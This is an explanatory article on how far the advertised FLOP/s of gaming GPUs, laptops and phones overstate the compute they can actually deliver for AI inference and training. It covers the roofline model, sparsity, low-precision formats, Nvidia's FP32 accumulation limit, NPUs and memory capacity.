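# Why the nominal FLOP/s of consumer devices overstates the compute usable for AI

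## Peak FLOP/s and what an AI workload needs from a chip

Gaming graphics cards, laptops and phones all contain processors that can run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Manufacturers state a top speed for these processors, usually in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Multiplying the number of these consumer devices by their stated, or nominal, speed gives an enormous total. How much of that computing power, or "compute", could be used for AI depends on what AI software needs from a chip besides arithmetic.

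The simplest version of the calculation is in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *How are compute assets distributed in the world*, where one contributor multiplied 12 million graphics cards a year by five years of sales and 20 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) per card, and got 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimated 3.98 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for all graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's AI chips (TPUs), including those in data centers. According to a note from December 2024, the figures probably reflect maximum rather than typical performance. On Tesla's earnings call of October 22, 2025, Elon Musk made a similar calculation in watts, in which 100 million parked cars with a kilowatt of AI hardware each would provide 100 gigawatts, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Parked Fleet as Global AI Network* (2025).

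Phones give the most striking totals. Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025), in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training*, rate a phone at 5 to 7 TFLOP/s and argue that phones and laptops together offer compute comparable to the cloud. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) counts more than 6.5 billion smartphones. At 5 TFLOP/s each, which is surely too high for the older ones, their combined peak is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, the data-center GPU commonly used as a yardstick, has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, so the phones would equal some 33 million H100s. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's total number of AI chips at around 20 million.

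The 20 million figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose chip count leaves out gaming GPUs, according to its *Methodology*. If the phone sum were a fair measure, the count would miss most of the world's AI compute. The answer also matters to regulators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming GPUs with 33 H100s and warns that a low monitoring threshold could intrude on consumer hardware. In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist DeLong (2026) does the sum and then discounts it heavily. DeLong guesses that data centers and other professionally run systems hold about 4 percent of the world's computing capacity but do 80 percent of the work.

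### How engineers calculate a peak

Nobody has to run a program to find a chip's peak. Engineers calculate it from three design figures:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, has 21,760 general-purpose arithmetic units, which the company calls CUDA cores. Each can perform one multiply-add per cycle, which counts as two operations, and the clock runs at 2.407 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these numbers gives the 104.8 TFLOP/s in Nvidia's specifications. The card reaches this figure only if every unit starts a new multiply-add in every cycle and the clock holds its "boost" rate throughout.

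A chip's calculated peak FLOP/s depends on the clock rate chosen. *Peak FLOPS*, by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, gives three rates for the A100, an older Nvidia data-center GPU. The highest is 1,410 MHz. For results on a standard supercomputer benchmark, Nvidia used to calculate the peak from 1,305 MHz, which the chip could sustain under that load, and HPE/Cray used the base clock of 1,095 MHz. The peak at the base clock is 22 percent lower than at 1,410 MHz, so the same measured performance is a larger share of peak and the machine looks more efficient.

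Tensor cores are the most important units for AI. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists largely of tables of learned numbers called weights. To process an input, the chip multiplies it by one table of weights after another. This operation, matrix multiplication, consists of a vast number of multiply-adds. Xue and colleagues found that it accounts for more than 99 percent of the operations in training Llama models, a family of language models from Meta. A tensor core multiplies small blocks of these tables at once, while a CUDA core handles a single pair of numbers. Work that software cannot arrange in blocks has to run on the CUDA cores, which are much slower.

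The H100 has 528 tensor cores, each of which performs 1,024 operations per cycle, and Lockwood multiplies these by 1.83 billion cycles per second to get the 989 TFLOP/s. The RTX 5090 has more tensor cores (680) and a faster clock, but its comparable peak is only 209.5 TFLOP/s. The same formula implies that each of its tensor cores performs 128 operations per cycle, an eighth of the H100's figure, so the number of cores is a poor guide to speed.

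Both of those peaks are for BF16, a number format that uses 16 bits per number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Arithmetic with fewer bits is faster but less exact. The H100 reaches 66.9 TFLOP/s in FP32 on its general-purpose cores, about a fifteenth of its BF16 peak on tensor cores. Peaks are therefore hard to compare unless their precision is known, and the "AI TOPS" in advertisements for gaming cards refer to a much lower precision than BF16. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that its total of 20 million is based on 8-bit peaks, while the phone calculation above divides by the H100's BF16 peak. The choice of precision hardly changes the ratio for most AI chips, because peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves.

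None of these figures measures memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. A model's weights are stored in the card's memory (VRAM, on a graphics card) and pass through a small cache on the chip to reach the arithmetic units. According to Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, the A100 has 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of up to 2,039 GB per second and a 40 MB cache. Llama 3 8B, a small language model with eight billion weights, takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is 400 times the size of that cache. The chip therefore has to fetch the weights from memory again each time it runs the model.

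### Training, inference and batch size

Inference is the use of a finished model. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, the software appends that token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. imec's *What is your GPU* describes the process in similar terms. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) divides inference into two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the user's entire prompt in parallel. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each token it reads the model's weights from memory and uses them only once, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of this phase.

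Training produces the weights. The chip runs the model forward over example text, measures the error in its predictions, and works backward through the tables to find how each weight should change. The backward pass needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The optimizer then adjusts the weights. Because the example text already exists, the chip can process thousands of tokens together.

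Batch size is the number of sequences (separate texts) that the chip processes together. It matters because the chip can read the weights from memory once and use them for every sequence in the batch. Generating the next token for ten users together takes ten times as much arithmetic as for one user, but hardly any more reading of weights.

### The roofline

A short calculation joins arithmetic and memory. Suppose a job needs F operations and moves Q bytes between memory and processor. The arithmetic takes F divided by the peak, and the data movement takes Q divided by the memory bandwidth. Chips can usually do both at once, so the job lasts about as long as the slower of the two. Dividing F by that time gives the speed of the job:

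attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Arithmetic intensity, F divided by Q, is the number of operations a workload performs for each byte it moves. Engineers call the formula the roofline because of the shape of its graph, in which attainable speed rises in proportion to intensity and then levels off at the peak. It levels off where intensity equals peak divided by bandwidth, a ratio called the "machine balance" in ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory. A workload with an intensity above this ratio is compute-bound, while one below it is memory-bound and would not run faster with faster tensor cores.

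In a hypothetical example, a card with a peak of 100 TFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second runs a model with five billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 10 GB. Producing one token takes about one multiply-add per weight, which counts as two operations, or about ten billion operations in total.

| Sequences in the batch | Time for arithmetic | Time to read the weights | Attainable speed | Share of peak |
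|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 ms | 10 ms | 1 TFLOP/s | 1% |
| 10 | 1 ms | 10 ms | 10 TFLOP/s | 10% |
| 100 | 10 ms | 10 ms | 100 TFLOP/s | 100% |
| 200 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 100 TFLOP/s | 100% |

With a single user, the card runs at one percent of its peak FLOP/s even when it is working properly. It reaches its peak at a batch of 100 sequences, and larger batches only take longer to process.

The pattern holds for matrix multiplication in general. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, derives it. Send t tokens through a table of weights with i inputs and o outputs, at 16 bits per number. The chip performs 2tio operations and moves 2(ti + io + to) bytes, so the intensity is

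tio / (ti + io + to)

When t is much smaller than i and o, io dominates the denominator and the intensity is roughly t. Nvidia's guide gives the example of a table with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. One token gives an intensity of 1 operation per byte. A batch of 512 gives 315 rather than 512, because at that size the inputs and outputs add noticeably to the traffic.

The t in this formula counts tokens, whether they belong to one sequence or many. One person's long prompt can therefore keep a chip's arithmetic units busy during prefill, while generating the answer leaves them idle. For the same reason, training, which processes thousands of tokens at a time, suits the hardware much better than chat with a single user.

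The roofline is an upper limit, and real programs run below it, so the invented card would not reach its 100 percent in practice. Large matrix multiplications on an H100 have ample intensity, yet How To Scale Your Model reports that the chip usually achieves only 80 to 85 percent of its claimed peak. A job may also be too small to occupy all the units. Nvidia's guide gives the example of a single thread (one stream of instructions) that performs 1,000 operations per byte but leaves nearly the whole GPU idle. Batching also has a limit. The model keeps a separate record of each sequence, the key-value cache, and must reread it for every new token, so Patel and Singh conclude that this part of the work stays memory-bound at any batch size.

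When several chips share a job, the same reasoning applies to the connections between them, with link bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth.

Engineers summarize all these losses with model FLOP/s utilization (MFU), which is the number of operations per second that the model requires as it runs, divided by the chip's peak at the precision used. Operations that the software repeats to save memory do not count. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses MFU to calculate that a cluster with a peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, running at 30 percent MFU, performs about 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gave a range of 20 to 70 percent for training. Data centers therefore also fall well short of their nominal speed, and a fair comparison with consumer devices has to discount the peak FLOP/s of both.

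MFU covers only the time a job is running. A gaming card that trains a model at 50 percent MFU for two hours a day averages about 4 percent of its peak FLOP/s over the day.

### Four reference workloads

The usable compute of a device is the number of operations it can deliver to a stated AI workload over a stated period, so it depends on the workload. The invented card delivers 1 TFLOP/s when serving one user and at most 100 TFLOP/s when serving a hundred at once. It may deliver almost nothing when running a model several times larger than its memory. Four workloads cover most of what people propose to do with consumer hardware, and they make very different demands on it.

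1. One user generates text on one device. The batch size is one and the intensity about 1 operation per byte at 16 bits, so memory bandwidth sets the speed and most of the peak goes unused.

2. One device, or a group of them, generates text for many users in batches. Intensity rises with the batch. The device needs enough memory for the weights and for every user's key-value cache, and enough users who want an answer at the same moment.

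3. Somebody trains a small model that fits on one or a few cards. Xue and colleagues put the matrix multiplications of training at 100 to 200 operations per byte and the optimizer at 1 or 2. The matrix multiplications dominate, so this workload has the best chance of coming near a card's peak.

4. Somebody trains a model too large for any single card. The weights of Llama 3 70B alone take up 140 GB at 16 bits, against 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090, and training needs room for a good deal more than the weights. Many cards must hold the model between them and exchange data throughout the run, so the speed of the links between them matters as much as their arithmetic.

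## What the advertised figure counts

Nvidia's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second) for the card's tensor cores, without naming a precision. That is sixteen times the BF16 peak of 209.5 TFLOP/s, although both figures describe the same tensor cores at the same clock rate. Nvidia's architecture paper lists the card's peak for each number format, and halving the advertised figure four times gives the BF16 peak.

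| Peak of the RTX 5090's tensor cores | TFLOP/s | Share of the advertised figure |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 3,352 | 100% |
| FP4, dense | 1,676 | 50% |
| FP8, dense, FP16 accumulation | 838 | 25% |
| FP8, dense, FP32 accumulation | 419 | 12.5% |
| BF16, dense, FP32 accumulation | 209.5 | 6.25% |

The step from sparse to dense drops the assumption that half of a model's weights are zero. The steps from FP4 to FP8 and from FP8 to BF16 each double the number of bits. The remaining halving occurs because gaming cards run at half speed when they add up the products inside a matrix multiplication (accumulation) in FP32.

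A program benefits from each factor of two in the advertised figure only if it meets the condition for that factor. Training in BF16 meets none of the conditions, so it is limited to 209.5 teraFLOP/s. The limit for training partly in FP8 is between 209.5 and 419. An image generator that runs in FP4 can in principle use 1,676, but hardly any program can use the full 3,352.

### Structured sparsity

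Nvidia's tensor cores can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern. In the usual pattern, 2:4, at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The software stores the other two along with their positions, and the tensor core uses the positions to pick out the matching inputs, which halves the number of multiplications. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them, and labels the result "effective" TFLOPS in a footnote to its specifications.

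Ordinary models do not contain these zeros, so someone has to delete half of the weights, which lowers accuracy. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) pruned Llama 3.1 8B in FP8 and tested it on 250 grade-school math problems. Its accuracy fell from 55 to 3 percent. A version that another group had retrained on 13 billion tokens after pruning scored 63 percent, so retraining can repair the damage. Less training may not be enough. In *SlideSparse*, Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, with and without the 2:4 pattern. The full model averaged 54.0 percent on reasoning tests, and the 2:4 model averaged 15.3 percent.

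Qin also explains why lowering precision is usually a better way to gain speed than sparsity. If the weights follow a bell curve, the two closest to zero in every group of four account for 13 percent of the sum of squares. Deleting them, as sparsity requires, causes an error of 36 percent, however precisely the software stores the rest. Rounding all the weights to four bits causes an error of about 12 percent. Sparsity is therefore worth considering only when the chip supports no lower precision.

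Even with a suitable model, sparsity seldom doubles the speed. In Qin's FP8 tests, sparse multiplications ran 1.65 times as fast as dense ones on an L40S (a data-center card), 1.42 times on an H100 and 1.33 times on an RTX PRO 6000 (a professional card). When the H100 ran a complete model, prefill became only 27 percent faster, because attention and several other parts of the model gain nothing from sparse weights. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports that sparse multiplications on a B200, the H100's successor, were sometimes slower than dense ones at small batch sizes and came close to double speed only at large ones. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports a median gain of only 6 percent across a model's layers on the MI300A. Shao and colleagues did measure a doubling on an A100, using eight-bit integers and 16,384 tokens at a time.

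The RTX 5090's headline figure depends on a more restrictive pattern than 2:4. For FP4, chips of its generation (Blackwell) group every eight weights into four adjacent pairs and keep only two pairs, so a large weight can be dropped because its neighbor is small. Qin tested this on the RTX PRO 6000, which contains the same chip as the RTX 5090, and found that multiplications ran 1.4 times as fast as in dense FP4. Pruning Llama 3.1 8B this way raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7 to 109. Nobody had published a model retrained for the pattern, so Qin retrained one on a billion tokens. It solved 13 percent of a set of math problems, while the dense FP4 model solved 46 percent. Longer training might have improved the result. For now, buyers have almost nothing to run at the advertised speed.

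The tensor core needs the zeros to lie along the direction in which it adds up products. This creates a further difficulty in training, because the backward pass multiplies by the same table of weights with rows and columns swapped. *Compression Trinity* (2026) points out that the zeros then no longer line up with the order in which the hardware reads them.

In 2026 the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used inference program, and of its companion LLM Compressor removed support for 2:4 sparsity. vLLM's documentation page *What is LLM Compressor?* cites a "lack of hardware support and user interest" as the reason.

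Milder pruning may recover part of the gain. Shao and colleagues deleted two weights in every eight, which left Qwen3 at 51.6 percent on the reasoning tests. Their software then spreads each group of eight over three overlapping windows of four, each of which satisfies the 2:4 rule. The eight weights then occupy twelve places, or 1.5 times as many, so a chip that runs sparse work twice as fast gains a speedup of 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33 times. They measured about 1.33 times on an RTX 4090 in FP8, and between 1.10 and 1.23 times on an RTX 5080 in BF16.

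Data-center chips lose the same factor of two, for the same reasons. Dense peaks are the right starting point for both kinds of hardware.

### How far FP8 and FP4 are in use

Low precision has worked much better in practice than sparsity. A four-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so NVFP4, Nvidia's version of FP4, gives each block of 16 numbers its own scale factor. *NVIDIA B200*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that inference in NVFP4 became mainstream with that chip. Leading open models now come in FP4 versions that match FP8's accuracy to within noise, at nearly twice the throughput. Older and smaller models may lose more accuracy. In Qin's tests, Llama 3.1 8B solved 60 percent of the math problems in BF16, 55 percent in FP8 and 46 percent in NVFP4.

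The gain in speed is smaller than the ratings imply. In a talk at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, NVIDIA (2025) reported that the image generator FLUX.1-dev ran 1.7 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16 on an RTX 5090, and 2.9 times as fast in FP4. The rated gains are twofold and eightfold. A total gain of 2.9 would result if three-quarters of the original running time shrank eightfold and the rest did not shrink, which is plausible for a program that keeps its more sensitive steps in higher precision.

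Many "four-bit" models never use the FP4 units. Storing the weights in four bits each saves memory and the time spent reading them from memory, but the software expands them to 16 bits before multiplying. The arithmetic therefore runs at the 16-bit rate rather than at 1,676 TFLOP/s.

FP8 training works on consumer cards too. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a model with two billion weights on RTX 5090s, doing 72 percent of the operations in FP8 and the rest in BF16. At the rated speeds, this mixture should be 1.56 times as fast as BF16 alone, but they measured 1.36 times. They estimated that the loss of quality was equivalent to losing about 2 percent of the compute. Their method follows the one DeepSeek used for its much larger V3 model.

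FP4 training is at an earlier stage. Nvidia gives a separate FP4 training speed for Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell data-center chips, so it evidently expects customers to train in that format. Luo and colleagues used FP8, on a card whose rated FP4 speed is four times its rated FP8 speed.

### The limit on FP32 accumulation

To compute one number in the output of a matrix multiplication, a tensor core multiplies many pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total. The inputs can be fairly imprecise because their errors partly cancel, but an imprecise total is more dangerous. FP16 has 11 significant binary digits, so above 2,048 it can represent only even numbers, and a program that keeps adding 1 to an FP16 total gets stuck at 2,048. With FP32, which has 24 digits, the same program reaches almost 17 million before getting stuck. Training software therefore normally keeps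 the totals in FP32 even if the inputs have only 16 or eight bits. In Nvidia's ratings, "FP32 accumulate" means that the totals are kept in FP32, as a reply in the developer-forum thread *Rtx 5090 Peak BF16 Tensor TFLOPS* explains.

The RTX 5090 multiplies FP16 numbers at 419 TFLOP/s when it accumulates the products in FP16, but at only 209.5 TFLOP/s when it accumulates them in FP32. For BF16, the more common format in training, Nvidia lists only the slower rate. FP32 accumulation also halves the FP8 rate but not the FP4 rate, so FP8 with FP32 accumulation runs at a quarter of the FP4 speed rather than half.

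Luo and colleagues call the tensor cores "artificially limited" in this respect, and Nvidia's own figures support the claim. The RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip design, GB202, and Nvidia rates it at 503.8 TFLOP/s in BF16, with no penalty for FP32 accumulation. The professional card has 752 working tensor cores to the gaming card's 680 and a 9 percent faster clock, which together explain a factor of 1.20. But its BF16 peak is 2.40 times the gaming card's, exactly twice what those differences explain.

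The RTX 4090 and the professional RTX 6000 Ada share a chip design but differ by the same factor of two, as do the RTX 3090 and the professional RTX A6000. The practice is therefore at least three generations old. The specifications give no reason for it, but it looks like a way of keeping professional customers on professional cards.

The limit also shows up in measurements. In *Rtx 5090 Spec's FP16 Tensor TFLOPS is ambiguous*, pengxuan.peng reported that matrix multiplications with FP32 accumulation ran 10 percent above the rated speed. The card was perhaps running above its official clock rate, as gaming cards often do when they are cool enough. The gain is still far short of the 100 percent needed to make up for the limit.

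Inference tolerates low precision better than training does, and a program that can accumulate in FP16 regains the factor of two. The H100 is rated at the same speed for FP16 and FP32 accumulation. Its FP8 figure makes it look slightly better than it is, however, because according to Luo and colleagues, chips of its generation keep only about 22 bits of precision in nominally FP32 accumulation.

### The same calculation for other chips

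The RTX 4090 has no FP4 units, so its highest rating is 1,321 TFLOP/s, for sparse FP8 with FP16 accumulation. Without sparsity, the rating falls to 661. Switching to FP32 accumulation halves it again to 330, and switching from FP8 to BF16 halves it to 165. Nvidia's ratings for the H100 halve only twice, once without sparsity and once from FP8 to BF16. The B200 adds FP4, so its rating halves three times, according to figures from Lenovo Press, a publisher of server guides.

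| Chip | Highest rated speed (TFLOP/s) | Format | Dense BF16 (TFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | FP4, sparse | 209.5 | 16 |
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | FP8, sparse | 165.2 | 8 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 4,030 | FP4, sparse | 503.8 | 8 |
| H100 | 3,958 | FP8, sparse | 989 | 4 |
| B200 | 18,000 | FP4, sparse | 2,250 | 8 |
| Rubin | 50,000 | FP4, sparse | 4,000 | 12.5 |

The other gaming cards in Nvidia's Blackwell paper, from the RTX 5070 to the RTX 5080, have the same ratio of 16 as the RTX 5090.

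These ratios distort comparisons between consumer and data-center hardware. An RTX 5090's highest advertised rating is 85 percent of an H100's, but its dense BF16 rate is only 21 percent of the H100's. Adding up advertised figures therefore overstates the gaming cards fourfold relative to H100s, before counting any other losses. Relative to the B200, the overstatement is twofold and comes entirely from the accumulation limit.

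Data-center chips can also have a high ratio. From the B200 to Rubin, Nvidia raised the dense FP4 rate from 9,000 to 35,000 TFLOP/s but the BF16 rate only from 2,250 to 4,000. If most AI work moves to FP4, BF16 will become a poor measure of usable compute, and the RTX 5090 will compare better than it does here. For inference, the RTX 5090 has a dense FP4 peak of 1,676 TFLOP/s, while the H100, which has no FP4 units, has a dense FP8 peak of 1,979.

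The advertised figure also exaggerates growth between generations. It rose by a factor of 2.5 from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, mostly because the newer figure counts operations in a smaller number format. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compares both cards in FP8 and reports an increase of 27 percent, and the BF16 figures show the same increase.

### The AI processors in phones and laptops

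Phones and newer laptops also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the main chip that does neural-network arithmetic at low power. Manufacturers usually rate NPUs in operations on eight-bit whole numbers (INT8). Microsoft, for example, requires at least 40 trillion of these operations per second for the laptops it brands as Copilot+ PCs. If each of the 6.5 billion smartphones in the sum were counted at that rating instead of 5 TFLOP/s, the total would be eight times as large.

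INT8 ratings do not convert into FLOP/s at a fixed rate. The H100 is twice as fast in INT8 as in BF16, and the RTX 5090 is four times as fast. Rubin runs INT8 at one-sixteenth of its BF16 speed, because Nvidia has given it only 250 trillion INT8 operations per second. Comparing INT8 ratings would therefore wrongly equate six or seven laptop NPUs with one Rubin GPU. Some NPUs also handle 16-bit floating-point numbers, generally more slowly than INT8.

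Eight-bit integers are adequate for much inference, and vLLM includes them among its standard formats. The narrow range of operations that NPUs support is a bigger obstacle. NPUs work best on a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications of known sizes. When a model contains a step that the NPU does not support, the software has to send it to the CPU or GPU and retrieve the result. Language models are a poor fit because the text gets longer with every token, which changes the matrix sizes. Training hardly fits at all because it needs a backward pass and more precise arithmetic.

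A chat uses only a small part of the rated compute. Suppose a phone whose NPU is rated at 40 trillion operations per second runs a model with three billion weights and writes 20 tokens per second. At two operations per weight for each token, it performs 0.12 trillion operations per second, or 0.3 percent of the rating. Reading the user's prompt at 500 tokens per second uses 7.5 percent. The NPU may still be the best place to run the model, because it drains the battery more slowly than the GPU would.

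### Sums that count too little

Some estimates are too low because they use figures that leave out the tensor cores. Reviews and hardware databases often list only the speed of a card's CUDA cores, also called shaders. StorageReview's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Workstation GPU Review* gives the RTX 5090 104.8 TFLOP/s in both FP32 and FP16, which is half the card's BF16 speed with tensor cores. Shader speed is also half of BF16 speed for the RTX 4090 and the RTX 3090. The LessWrong estimate of 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s may contain this error, since it assumes 20 TFLOP/s per card, which is close to the shader speed of an RTX 3070. That card reaches 40.6 TFLOP/s in BF16.

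FP32 figures understate data-center chips far more than gaming cards, because the H100's shaders are so much slower than its tensor cores. In FP32, an RTX 5090 appears to be 1.6 times as fast as an H100. A worldwide sum of FP32 speeds therefore understates the compute of modern gaming cards but greatly overstates their share of the total.

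## How memory capacity limits the models a device can run or train

Comparing cards by peak speed assumes that the data is already in their memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and an H100 has 80 GB, but the largest open models take up hundreds of gigabytes. If a model does not fit, the user has to shrink it, keep part of it in slower memory or storage, or split it across several cards.

A model takes up as much memory on a slow chip as on a fast one, and cards that work separately each need a complete copy. The largest model they can run therefore depends on the memory of one card, not the total. This limits consumer cards even though they have plenty of memory relative to their arithmetic speed. It takes 4.7 RTX 5090s to match the BF16 peak of one H100, and together they have 151 GB, almost twice as much as the H100.

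### What has to fit during inference

The weights, also called parameters, come first: 16 GB for Llama 3 8B at 16 bits.

The key-value cache comes on top. For every token of the text so far, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it consults when it produces later tokens. Patel and Singh give the size of the cache in bytes, at 16 bits per number:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

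Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and eight key-value heads with 128 numbers each. Storing both a key and a value at two bytes per number takes 131,072 bytes per token. A conversation of 4,096 tokens therefore takes up 537 MB, and one of 131,072 tokens takes up 17.2 GB, which is more than the model itself. The older Llama 2 7B has 32 key-value heads instead of eight, so its cache is four times as large per token. DeepSeek's recent models compress the keys and values further, to roughly a tenth of what the original design needed.

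Each sequence in a batch has its own cache, so memory also limits the batch size. With Llama 3 8B loaded at 16 bits, an RTX 5090 has 16 GB left, enough for 29 conversations of 4,096 tokens. An H100 has 64 GB left, enough for 119. The hypothetical card in the roofline example needed a batch of 100 to reach its peak. A card can therefore run well below its peak because it lacks memory for a larger batch, even when the model fits and many users are waiting.

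Many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which suits consumer cards poorly because it reduces arithmetic, which gaming cards have in abundance, but needs more memory. Each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of weights (the experts), but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Mixtral 8×7B, an open model from Mistral, uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights for any one token but takes up 93 GB.

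DeepSeek's V3, a model of this kind, has 671 billion weights. At 8 bits each, they take up 671 GB, so storing them takes at least 21 cards of 32 GB, which leaves only 1 GB in total for the key-value cache. Nine H100s would also be enough, as would five H200s, a later version with 141 GB.

### What has to fit during training

Training also needs a gradient for each weight, which the backward pass computes. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two more numbers per weight, running averages of the gradient and of its square, and uses them to set the size of the next update. In the usual mixed-precision recipe, matrix multiplications use BF16 and the optimizer uses FP32.

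| Stored for each parameter | Format | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for the multiplications | BF16 | 2 |
| Gradient | BF16 | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight | FP32 | 4 |
| Average gradient | FP32 | 4 |
| Average squared gradient | FP32 | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

Training needs the master copy because it changes the weights in tiny steps, which BF16 can round away. Adding 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 1 leaves it at 1, so the weight gets stuck just as an FP16 running total does. Some software does without the FP32 copy, and *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum at 12 bytes per parameter.

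At 16 bytes per parameter, an RTX 5090's 32 GB holds two billion parameters and an H100's 80 GB holds five billion. DeepSeek's V3 would need 10.7 TB, which is the memory of 336 RTX 5090s or 135 H100s, so data centers also have to split large models across GPUs.

The formula excludes activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. They grow with the number of tokens in the batch and can take up more memory than the weights. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025), which describes a program for training language models on gaming cards, reports that a 16 GB card without special measures could train a model with 0.5 billion parameters, six sequences at a time, but ran out of memory with 1.5 billion. This fits the formula, which allows one billion parameters in 16 GB before activations.

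### How much memory people have

Few owners have a card with 32 GB of memory. The best evidence is a monthly survey of users' computers by Valve (2026), which runs the online game store Steam. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) gives the main results for November 2026. The table lists them with the largest model that each memory size could hold if nothing else used the memory.

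| VRAM | Inference, 16-bit weights | Inference, 4-bit weights | Training, 16 bytes per parameter | Share of Steam systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 4 billion | 16 billion | 0.5 billion | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 6 billion | 24 billion | 0.75 billion | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 8 billion | 32 billion | 1 billion | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 12 billion | 48 billion | 1.5 billion | 2.3% |
| 32 GB | 16 billion | 64 billion | 2 billion | 1.4% (September) |

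Another 19 percent of systems had less than 8 GB in September. If that share has held, slightly more than half of Steam's users have 8 GB or less. The RTX 5090 was in 0.38 percent of systems.

The survey's memory figures are unreliable. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that the 16 GB share fell by more than nine points in November with no matching change in the list of graphics cards, and suggests a reporting bug. The September figures look more doubtful. Valve counted 27 percent of systems at 16 GB that month, but the listed cards with that much memory add up to 15 percent at most, even if every model sold in both 8 GB and 16 GB versions is counted as the larger one. Including all unlisted cards, which make up 9 percent of systems, would raise the total to 24 percent at most. The most likely explanation is that Steam also counted graphics processors built into the main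 chip, which use the computer's own memory. HotHardware had already blamed a quirk of the survey when 16 GB first became the most common size in the summer.

The Steam survey covers gamers who agreed to take part, so the average computer probably has less graphics memory. The most common graphics chip in gaming laptops in September was the laptop RTX 4060, which has 8 GB. Ordinary laptops and phones have a single memory, which the AI model has to share with the operating system and every open app. Microsoft requires 16 GB for a Copilot+ PC, and phones mostly have between 4 and 16 GB. At four bits per weight, a model with three billion weights takes 1.5 GB and fits comfortably on a phone with 8 GB, while one with eight billion would take up half the phone's memory.

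Memory has also become expensive. According to Patel and Singh, a shortage of the fast memory in data-center chips began in 2025 and should last at least until the end of 2027. TechRadar (2026) describes a worsening shortage for consumers too. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) reports that the shortage has raised graphics card prices, especially for cards with more than 8 GB of memory.

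It is less clear that the shortage has changed what manufacturers sell. Nvidia brought back the 12 GB version of the RTX 3060, a card from 2021, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), which is a small sign of a return to older designs. The survey cannot settle the question because it counts computers in use, not monthly sales. The apparent rise of 16 GB cards, from 6.8 percent in August 2025 to about a quarter in July 2026, is also not good evidence that the prices failed to deter buyers. Notebookcheck (2026) reports that Valve corrected errors in how Steam reads VRAM during that period, so part of the rise may be an artifact.

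### Quantization

The easiest way to reduce the memory needed for inference is quantization, which means storing the weights in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four cuts their size by three-quarters. Rounding every weight to the nearest available value would lose more accuracy than necessary, so the common methods try to limit the damage. GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, and according to Patel and Singh it can process a model with 175 billion weights in a few GPU-hours. AWQ protects the small share of weights that multiply the largest inputs.

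Storing only the weights in four bits usually reduces a model's accuracy modestly. The loss is larger if the activations, the numbers the weights are multiplied by, also have four bits, as they must for a card to use its FP4 units. In models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few activations are around a hundred times larger than the rest, and a format with sixteen values cannot represent both the large and the small ones well. This may be part of the reason Llama 3.1 8B lost so much accuracy in Qin's FP4 test.

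Quantization increases the size of model a device can hold by only about a factor of four. At four bits, Llama 3 70B shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB, still too large for an RTX 5090. At three bits, it takes up 26 GB, plus a little for scale factors, which leaves room for about four conversations of 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 needs eleven of these cards even at four bits.

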